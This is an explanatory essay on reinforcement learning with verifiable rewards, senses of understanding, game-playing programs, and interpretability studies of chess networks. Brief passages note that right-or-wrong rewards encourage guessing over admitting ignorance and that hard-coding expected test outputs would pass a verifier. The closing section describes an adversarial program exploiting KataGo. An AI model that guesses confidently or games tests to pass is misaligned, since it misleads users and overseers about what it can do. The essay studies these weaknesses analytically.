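# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: why it raises task performance and what it leaves open about understanding

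## Verifiable rewards, task performance and three senses of understanding

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains an AI system by having it attempt tasks, checking each result automatically with a program, and making the successful attempts more likely. AI companies use it to build reasoning models, language models that write out their working at length before they answer. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant method for the later stages of training these models. RLVR raises scores in mathematics and programming, but people disagree about whether the higher scores also show that a model understands these subjects, partly because they use "understand" in several senses.

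### One arithmetic problem

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's book on training language models, includes a worked example that asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. Suppose a model makes four attempts. The first lists the eight primes from 2 to 19 and adds them correctly to get 77. The second counts 1 as a prime and gets 78. The third leaves out 2 and gets 75. The fourth also counts 1 as a prime, but makes an addition error of one and gets 77. A program extracts the last number from each attempt, compares it with the answer key and returns 1, 0, 0 and 1. Training then makes attempts like the first and fourth more likely.

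This example illustrates most of the basic vocabulary. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives every possible next token a probability. A token is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the choice is partly random, one question can produce four different attempts. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible next move a probability, the moves here being tokens. The base model is the language model before reinforcement learning, with whatever it has learned from predicting text. A reasoning model's chain of thought is the working it writes before its final answer. The verifier is the program that checks the answer, and the reward is the 1 or 0 it returns.

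The fourth attempt earned full marks despite its two mistakes because an outcome reward depends only on the final result, not on the steps that led to it. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, was trained with rewards of this kind. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the verifier gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required output format, and nothing scored the reasoning itself. The stated advantage is that the model can try any approach that leads to the correct answer. Some researchers score the individual steps instead. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) notes that these "process" rewards give more frequent feedback than a single mark at the end. They could also catch the false prime in the fourth attempt, but only with a way to judge each step, which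 comparing two numbers cannot do.

The goal of the training has a short mathematical form. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) writes it as

max over θ of E[R(y, y\*)], with R(y, y\*) = 1 if y matches y\*, and 0 otherwise.

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model, y for the model's output, y\* for the answer in the key, and E for the average over the training problems and over the model's attempts at them. If the model reaches 77 on half of its attempts, its expected reward on that problem is 0.5, which is also its success rate. With a right-or-wrong reward the two are the same quantity, so RLVR pushes directly on the success rate and on nothing else. (The size of each push depends on the training algorithm. A common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem.)

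Verifiable rewards favour guessing over admitting ignorance, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* points out. An admission of ignorance earns 0, while a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. This matters when an answer is taken as a sign of what the model understands, because the answer may be a guess. One proposed fix has the model state its confidence along with its answer and rewards it for getting both right.

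### Checked answers and human preferences

Before RLVR, the best-known way of applying reinforcement learning to language models was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and say which they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions supply the reward. Lambert illustrates the difference with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. Scoring the reply means judging its clarity, completeness and helpfulness, and no key holds the one correct explanation. A request for a program that computes Fibonacci numbers is another matter. The verifier runs the program and tests whether it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. If all three tests pass, the reward is 1. (Some set-ups give partial credit for passing some of the tests.)

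Human preference rewards and answer-key rewards fail in different ways. A human judge can prefer an explanation because it sounds as if the writer understood the subject, and the preference model will learn that preference. An answer key avoids this problem but covers only what it tests, so a program that merely stored the three expected Fibonacci values would also pass. In practice, the two methods are combined. Reasoning models still go through a large amount of RLHF, according to Lambert, so when a finished model explains its answer well, the polish of the explanation may be due more to human preferences than to checked results.

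Lambert and colleagues introduced the name RLVR in 2024 in their work on Tülu 3, a family of openly released language models. Lambert recalls that they first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name suited arithmetic, where an answer can be checked against a single stored one, but not programming, where many different programs solve the same problem and a test can check any of them. In both cases, a program can verify the result. The idea is older than the name. Lambert calls learning from whether an answer is correct almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and game-playing programs such as AlphaZero had already learned only from the results of their games. Language-model researchers had tried versions of it in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, and then DeepSeek-R1 were the first models to use it successfully on a scale that the rest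 of the industry copied.

### What a score measures

Task performance is the success rate on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. The same model can score higher if it may write a longer chain of thought or make several attempts, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts and how much computation were allowed.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Richard Skemp, a British mathematics educator, gave an example in his 1976 article *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*. A boy had learned to find the third angle of a triangle by adding the two given angles and subtracting the sum from 180 degrees. He got ten questions right this way. He then used the same method on five questions about exterior angles, the angles outside the triangle between one side and the extension of another, and got them all wrong. If the given angles are 50 and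 60 degrees, his method yields 70, which is the third angle inside the triangle, while the exterior angle next to it is 110. His task performance was 100% on the first set, zero on the second and 67% on the two together. All three figures are accurate, but a teacher couldn't tell from any of them what the boy understood.

### Three senses of understanding

Skemp separated "instrumental" understanding, which is having a rule and being able to use it, from "relational" understanding, which is knowing both what to do and why. His examples cover more than this contrast, and they sort quite naturally into three senses of understanding that philosophers now distinguish.

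Take his account of finding his way around a strange town. At first he learned fixed routes: from his lodgings to a colleague's office, from the office to the refectory. Later he wandered about until he had a map of the town in his mind. On a good day the two kinds of knowledge produce the same walk, and an onlooker would have trouble telling them apart. They separate after a wrong turn, when the person with the routes is lost and the person with the map works out another way. The map is an example of model-based understanding: having and using an internal representation of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. (For a town, the relevant dependence is which streets can be reached from which.)

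The philosopher Finnur Dellsén gives a stricter version. In *Beyond Explanation* he holds that someone understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations around it. Since accuracy and comprehensiveness come in degrees, so does this kind of understanding. A physicist can understand Brownian motion better than a graduate student, who understands it better than a first-year. This is useful in a dispute about machines because it allows an answer other than yes or no. Dellsén also counts knowing what does not depend on what as part of understanding, and the boy in the triangle example lacked this knowledge.

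Explanatory understanding is being able to say why something is so and what would follow if it were changed. The boy lacked it. He could apply his formula, but he could not say that it worked because the three interior angles add up to 180 degrees, so he could not tell when it would fail. Reciting the reason would not have been enough. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that a person can have a correct explanation without grasping it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports a similar view from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone can accept on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, and still have little sense of how the two claims connect. For Hills, understanding why involves being able to use the connection, for instance by drawing new inferences from it.

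This caution applies especially to language models. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) observes that fluent explanation has long been taken as a sign of understanding in people. Language models now produce such explanations routinely, but they have also trained on a huge number of explanations written by people. A correct explanation from a model is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same explanation from a pupil who has never read one. The second half of the definition, answering questions about what would change, is harder to satisfy from memory.

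The model-based and explanatory senses usually occur together, since most explanations draw on a good map of dependences. Dellsén argues for separating them with Jonathan Kvanvig's example of a physical system in which an electron goes left or right purely by chance, with equal odds. Nothing explains why it went left rather than right on a given occasion, yet someone who knows that the outcome depends on nothing else in the system understands the system better than someone still looking for a hidden cause. The example is contested, as Kareem Khalifa has replied that the odds themselves explain the outcome. Conversely, a person who sees that a tumble-dryer has stopped because it is unplugged understands why it stopped, even with almost no idea how it works.

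Semantic understanding is grasping what one's words or symbols mean. Skemp imagines children who learn music only as marks on paper, without ever connecting a mark with a sound. They know the names of the lines and that a minim is worth two crotchets, and with enough drill they could move a tune from C major to A major. An examiner with an answer key would pass them, but most people would still say they were missing something important.

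Some philosophers think that language models are permanently in the children's position, because they tie meaning to consciousness or to contact with the world. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) makes a version of the argument that relies on neither. A speaker learns a set of concepts and a mapping from those concepts to words. A language model receives only the words and learns how they follow one another. If two different sets of concepts would produce the same patterns among the words, the model cannot determine from the patterns which set the speakers had in mind. The argument's weak point is that it depends on two such sets being possible for something as complex as a human language, which is uncertain. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious and first asks what Gottlob Frege's and Bertrand Russell's theories of meaning require of a word or a sentence.

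### Whether people understand the result

All three senses concern understanding by the system. Whether people understand what the system has produced is a separate question, though discussions of AI often confuse the two. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish understanding *in* language models from understanding *with* them, but accept that the second depends partly on the first. Still, one can occur without the other. A computer can confirm that every step of a proof is valid even if no mathematician can follow the proof, and a student can learn a great deal from a tide table, although the table has no understanding.

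Long before language models, philosophers debated the related question of whether telling people something can be enough to make them understand it. Telling someone that the next train is at 4:15 is enough for them to know it. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding cannot be passed on this way, and students may not understand diabetes even after a teacher explains it. Others reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, that answering "traffic" to "why are you late?" gives the listener understanding immediately, because the listener already knows enough about roads and meetings to make use of the word. On either view, a correct result from a machine can leave its readers knowing that something is true with very little idea why.

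### What a rise in the score could be evidence for

A rise in checked performance is evidence of understanding, in any of these senses, to the extent that a system without that understanding would have been less likely to achieve it. A convinced sceptic about the semantic sense will say that no score counts, because the children with the silent music could also score full marks. The model-based and explanatory senses are more open to evidence, since a system that lacks them ought to go wrong somewhere, but the tasks have to include the place where it goes wrong.

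*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) reports conversations with Benny, a twelve-year-old in an American programme in which pupils worked alone, an aide marked their answers against a key, and 80% was enough to move on. This training signal is close to an outcome reward. Benny's teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics. Yet he turned fractions into decimals by adding the numerator and denominator and then placing a decimal point, so that 2/10 became 1.2, and 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5. To multiply decimals, he counted the decimal places in the question, which gave him the correct answer of .024 for .2 × .3 × .4, but he used the same rule for addition and got .07 for .3 + .4. When he scored below 80%, he looked for the pattern in the key's answers and changed his own to fit, which he called "a wild goose chase".

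Erlwanger concluded that mastery of content and skill does not imply understanding. Benny is one child, and a pass mark of 80% leaves room for many wrong rules. A large and varied set of hard problems leaves less room, because a rule like adding the top of a fraction to the bottom would soon produce wrong answers. That is the best reason for taking a reasoning model's scores more seriously than Benny's. But Benny believed that fractions had a hundred different kinds of rules, and a language model has room for vastly more. Beckmann and Queloz, who argue that language models do develop forms of understanding, find that shallow rules of thumb keep operating alongside deeper mechanisms in the same model. A rise in the score could therefore come from better rules of thumb or from deeper mechanisms.

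Erlwanger found the faulty rules by asking Benny how he got his answers. Skemp also thought that talking to a pupil was almost certainly the best way to find out, because it is hard to infer a pupil's thinking from marks on paper. A language model's replies in conversation are themselves products of its training, so its account of how it reached 77 needs checking too. Unlike Benny's teacher, researchers can also measure what happens inside the network.

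## How game-playing programs learned to beat people

Researchers trained programs on the results of games long before they trained language models on checked answers, and the game programs are still the clearest examples of such training surpassing human ability. But a program can play better than people without learning. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching huge numbers of positions and scoring them with a formula that people had designed.

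*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Stockfish, a later program with a very similar design that won the 2016 computer chess championship. Stockfish scores a position by multiplying features such as the pieces on each side, the pawn structure and king safety by a weight for each, then adding the results. Programmers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Most of the chess knowledge in such a program comes from people. The program looks ahead with alpha-beta search, which skips any line of play that provably cannot affect its choice of move. If one move guarantees at least a draw and another allows a reply that wins the game for the opponent, the program can reject the losing move without examining the other replies to it.

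Chess suited this approach better than some other games did. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, which makes roughly 10^123 possible sequences. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, so the figure is nearer 10^360. Nobody had managed to write a good formula for scoring a Go position, either. Backgammon also has too many continuations to search deeply, because each of the 21 possible dice rolls allows about 20 legal moves, which gives several hundred continuations at every turn.

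### TD-Gammon

Backgammon was the first game in which learning from results produced a program close to the best human players. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimates the expected outcome from a given position. The program chooses a move by scoring every position it could reach and picking the best. During training, it plays both sides. It starts from random weights, so it plays badly at first, and its earliest games can last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play.

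The "temporal difference" in the title refers to a method of using a game's result to correct the estimates made earlier in the game. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning before a move and 50% after it. Training shifts the earlier estimate towards the later one. At the end of the game the actual result replaces the next estimate, so over many games the results influence the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening.

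A network that received only the number of checkers at each point on the board learned from the results of 200,000 games to play about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. The versions of TD-Gammon that challenged champions also used hand-designed features from Neurogammon. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. Players also learned from the program. For 30 years, experts had made a risky move called slotting with certain opening rolls, but it virtually disappeared from tournaments after TD-Gammon's analysis favoured an alternative.

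TD-Gammon's estimates of positions were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which should have been too much for master-level play. Tesauro's explanation is that the positions a player chooses between are very similar, so the network makes similar errors on them and still ranks them correctly. A program can therefore choose moves very well even when its individual estimates are rather poor.

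### AlphaGo

Go took another two decades. DeepMind's AlphaGo made the breakthrough, and of all the game-playing programs it is the most like today's reasoning models, because it learned first from people and then from the results of games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict the human player's move, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on an online server. This network, the counterpart of a base model, predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions it had not seen.

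DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself. A win earned +1, a loss earned −1, and nothing before the end of the game earned anything. After a win, training made every move the network had played more likely. After a loss, it made every move less likely. In symbols, the change to the network's weights ρ was proportional to

z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ,

where z is the result and p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the move a that it played in position s. About 1.3 million games, played in one day, produced a network that won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations per move. The best earlier network to have learned only by imitation had won 11%.

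This is an outcome reward, and it has the same flaw as in the four attempts at the sum of primes, since a bad move in a won game is encouraged as much as a good one. The method works because bad moves turn up more often in lost games, so over a million games they are discouraged more than they are encouraged.

A separate network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. When DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, its average squared error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones, because it had memorised how particular games ended. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

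In matches, AlphaGo combined its networks with a search. The search worked better when moves were suggested by the network trained to imitate people than by the stronger network trained on game results. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five faster, informal games. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

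### Learning without human games

Unlike its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it started from random play, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

In the same work, DeepMind compared imitation directly with self-play by training a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Agreement with experts is therefore an imperfect measure of strength at the game.

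Later in 2017, AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with a separate network trained for each game. The figures below come from the original account by Silver and colleagues. Each match had 100 games, with a minute per move.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
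| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

In a longer chess match, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost 6, as Boing Boing's *Neural-net powered AI "crushes" top chess engine* (2018) reported. DeepMind's later account, *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and go*, gives the training time for Go as 13 days instead of 34 hours. The training times were short only because 5,000 specialised processors were generating games at once. A person playing one game of chess an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million games.

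During a game, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for its opponent, Stockfish. It used its network to pick out the positions worth examining.

### One turn of the AlphaZero cycle

In an example with invented numbers, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. Given the position, the network returns a probability for each move, p = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), and a value, v = 0.10, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. So A is the most probable move, and the value puts the player to move slightly ahead.

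A search now tests that opinion. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, asks the network to evaluate it and carries the value back up the line. At each step the simulation takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far after that move, and U is a bonus for moves that the network likes or that the search has neglected:

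U = constant × p × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move).

Suppose that A looked good at first, but that the search then found a strong reply to it. With the constant set to 1, the search might go like this:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network's probability p | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Visits after 100 simulations | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Average value Q | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
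| Bonus U | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Q + U | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Visits after 200 simulations | 60 | 130 | 10 |
| Search probability π | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

If the values hold steady, the second hundred simulations all go to B. The share of visits each move received becomes a new set of probabilities, π, which favours B. (In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. It also mixed some random noise into p at the start of each search, so that a move the network had wrongly dismissed could still get a trial.)

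The program picks its move at random according to π, say B, and carries on to the end of the game with a fresh search at every turn. The player who faced this position wins, so z = 1. The network then trains to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result, here (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. The middle term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. It multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and reverses the sign: −(0.30 log 0.60 + 0.65 log 0.30 + 0.05 log 0.10) = 1.05. The last term is a small penalty on large weights θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games. Without this penalty, the loss is 1.86. If training raises the probability of B and slightly raises the position's value, giving p = (0.50, 0.42,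 0.08) and v = 0.20, the loss falls to 1.54.

The final result enters this loss only through v. The move probabilities are trained to match π, which comes from a search of the current position. This is a large improvement on AlphaGo's earlier method of rewarding every move in a won game. If the winner blundered on move 40, a good search will probably have favoured better moves, so training towards π will make the network less likely to repeat the blunder, even though the game was won. The value estimate is still distorted, because v at move 40 is trained towards +1, but such errors tend to average out over millions of games.

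In the next cycle, the search starts from a better network and so produces better targets. AlphaGo Zero's ratings show how much the search adds. The finished program rated 5,185 with search, while its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, rated 3,055. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Search therefore still gave even the finished network much stronger play to learn from.

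### Why the cycle can pass its teachers, and how language models differ

A program that imitates experts has no obvious way to become much better than them. AlphaZero avoids this limit by learning without human examples. Reasoning models do start from human text, but AlphaGo's history suggests that such a start holds a program back by an uncertain amount without preventing it from surpassing people. AlphaGo Master, which started with human games and then trained by the newer method, beat top professionals 60–0 online. It lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, but the two also received different information about the board, so the human start may not explain the whole gap.

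Language models could hardly do without human text. When two random players play Go, one of them wins, so a program can learn from its very first game. A language model with random weights would produce random tokens that almost never contained a correct answer, so its reward would almost always be 0 and it would have practically nothing to learn from. Training on human text first brings the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds.

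The rules of a game also settle its result exactly, and that result is what the player is trying to achieve, so a player who wins with odd-looking moves has still won. An answer key can be just as exact about whether a number is 77, but the people who wrote the problem usually cared about the method too, and the number serves as a proxy for it. The more ways there are to reach a right answer by a wrong method, the less information a correct answer provides for training. Many requests, such as the one to explain opportunity cost, have no exact check at all.

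A game-playing program can easily generate new games to learn from. Once AlphaZero began training, it needed only processor time and no new material from anyone. Tesauro recognized in 1995 that this would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. A program can generate practically unlimited experience in a simulated game, he noted, while one learning to trade in a financial market may have only a fixed set of past prices. Language models fall between these cases. A program can generate endless arithmetic problems with answers, but a person or another system has to write hard mathematics or programming problems and supply reliable answers or tests. The model can attempt each problem as many times as its developers will pay for, but repeated attempts at old problems provide less variety than new games.

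Search is probably the difference that matters most for learning. AlphaZero has the exact rules of the game, so it can work out which position follows any move and look ahead as far as time allows. RLVR often has no equivalent step. It favours whole attempts that earned a reward, much as AlphaGo's second stage favoured the moves in won games. A model can try an approach in its chain of thought and then abandon it, which is a kind of looking ahead. But the same policy writes the attempt and judges whether to abandon it, without an outside rule for valuing a half-finished argument. Searching over text is also harder because a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, while a Go player has about 250 moves to choose from.

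Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games stay close and their results stay informative. A fixed set of problems does not get harder as the model improves. GRPO works by comparing better and worse attempts at the same problem, so a model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. Developers therefore have to keep finding problems of the right difficulty.

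Tesauro warned that a program learning by playing itself, without dice to vary its games, might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself. AlphaGo's developers guarded against this by drawing opponents from a pool of earlier versions, and AlphaZero's by adding noise to the search. The resulting programs beat the strongest players, but these precautions did not remove every weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, a program of the AlphaZero type, often mishandled ladders, a capturing pattern that novices learn, and that researchers have found ways to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs.

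## What superhuman game networks represent and what they miss

A network that learns chess only by playing against itself might acquire something like a player's knowledge, such as which pieces are in danger, how safe each king is, and what will follow an exchange. Or it might acquire a huge stock of rules of thumb that happen to produce good moves. Its game results can't show which it has learned, so researchers have measured what goes on inside such networks and searched for positions that the programs play badly. They have found a good deal of structure inside chess networks, and a weakness in Go programs that lets an opponent too weak to beat amateurs defeat them.

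### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

When a network processes a position, each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the ones it receives. A probe is a simple classifier or formula that researchers train to read one piece of information from a layer's activations, such as whether a player can capture the opposing queen. If the probe works on new positions, the layer contains that information in an easily extracted form.

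In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in the network's activations. They took many of the concepts from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more, including pins, forks and features of the pawn structure. Each probe was a weighted sum of a layer's 16,384 activations. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, which limited how much the probe itself could compute. The positions came from human games, which were not part of AlphaZero's training.

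The probe for Stockfish's overall score passed 0.75 at the tenth layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Early in AlphaZero's training, the same kind of probe had recovered very little, so the network had developed this information through play. Another probe could tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and its accuracy rose through the layers. Because such a threat depends on a move that nobody has made yet, McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins.

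Even the probe's mistakes made sense. In 12 of its most extreme errors, it rated the position better for White than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because Stockfish's search plays exchanges out, but AlphaZero's network has more need to account for it.

Probes recovered some concepts poorly or not at all, and many of these concerned pawns. A more basic problem is that a probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the concept. A network may also contain information that does not affect its moves. McGrath and colleagues accept that their method shows correlation, not causation. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to alter that information inside the network and see whether the move changes.

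### Look-ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the AlphaZero type, and studied only the network that proposes moves. This network had learned from the searches of an earlier Leela network. It chooses each move in a single pass, yet still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

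They wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance. Starting with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they threw out every puzzle that a weaker version of Leela could solve and then kept those that the full network solved, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A person would find the knight move by thinking of the rook move first. Jenner and colleagues asked whether anything similar happens inside the network. (They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.)

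Their main tool was activation patching. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so it is possible to interfere with one square at a time:

1. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that alters which move is best.
2. Run the network on the changed board and store its activations.
3. Run it on the original board, but at one square in one layer, swap in the stored activations.
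4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

If swapping the activations at h4 spoils the network's answer, the network needed information in those activations. The change to the board has to be subtle, because a crude change would affect nearly everything. Jenner and colleagues therefore chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network's.

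They measured the fall in log odds, the logarithm of the correct move's probability divided by the combined probability of all other moves. Patching the third move's landing square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. For a demanding comparison, they excluded that square, the first move's landing square and the square they had changed, then used the most influential of the remaining 61 in each puzzle. The average fall was 0.55, which would turn 50% into about 37%.

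The team also traced some of the routes the information takes. In a transformer, the type of network used here and in language models, components called attention heads carry information between positions, which here are squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carries it from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero, one number among about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. In the example, blocking the rook heads from carrying information out of h4 should keep the network from registering that a rook there gives checkmate. This kind of blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions.

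A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of the accuracy came from what the network had learned in training rather than from the probe itself.

All these figures come from puzzles that Leela solves, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. Their selection of puzzles also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines.

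Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this last point using 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if it were comparing the two. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and, very weakly, the seventh. But the mechanism varied a great deal with the type of puzzle. The attention head in the twelfth layer mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. It also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate than in those that did not.

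Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may matter less than it seems for model-based understanding, because a network that represents a future move and uses its consequences in selecting the present one relies on a dependence between parts of the game, even if it does so through patterns. The variation between puzzle types is a bigger limitation. It suggests a collection of partial mechanisms, and it is unclear how well they cover unfamiliar positions.

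### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues probed for human concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people might not have. They compared lines of play that its search selected with lines it rejected and looked for a pattern in the activations that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if example positions helped a weaker version of the network choose AlphaZero's move in other positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining patterns because these were not clearly more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

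Schut and colleagues also tested whether the patterns found by their method can affect play. When they pushed AlphaZero's activations towards a concept that people had already labelled, it solved more puzzles on that theme.

Four grandmasters took part in the human study, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and the fourth just below 2700. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the new concepts, four per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the main lines from its search. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

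| Grandmaster | Puzzles per phase | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth grandmaster gained only one puzzle. The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, since an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and the study had no untaught players for comparison.

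In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance left a weakness near Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen in a later line. The grandmaster, who called the detour "clever", had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the teaching and solved two of four afterwards. On a different concept, playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but missed its move in a later one.

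The grandmasters' improvement on new positions after studying AlphaZero's moves is some evidence that the network contains ideas general enough for a person to learn. If the moves came from unconnected rules, each fitting a single position, studying a few of them should not have helped with new positions. The improvement is not evidence that AlphaZero has explanatory understanding, because it supplied only moves and lines of play, and the grandmasters worked out the reasons.

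In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) found that professional players now leave more interdependent fights unresolved than they did before AlphaGo, although the trend began around 2008.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. Judging which groups are safe from capture is a basic skill. KataGo learned it through self-play and normally judges groups far better than people do.

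Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. Their method was close to AlphaZero's, except that the adversary always played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first adversary won because KataGo, when playing without search, sometimes passed too early and lost under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The team fixed this with a hand-written rule, after which this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

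Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, using just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. This adversary wins on the board by leading KataGo to build a ring of stones around a group of the adversary's own. It then surrounds the ring and captures all of it by filling the empty points next to it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

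More search helps KataGo against the adversary less than one would expect. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of simulations it runs before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

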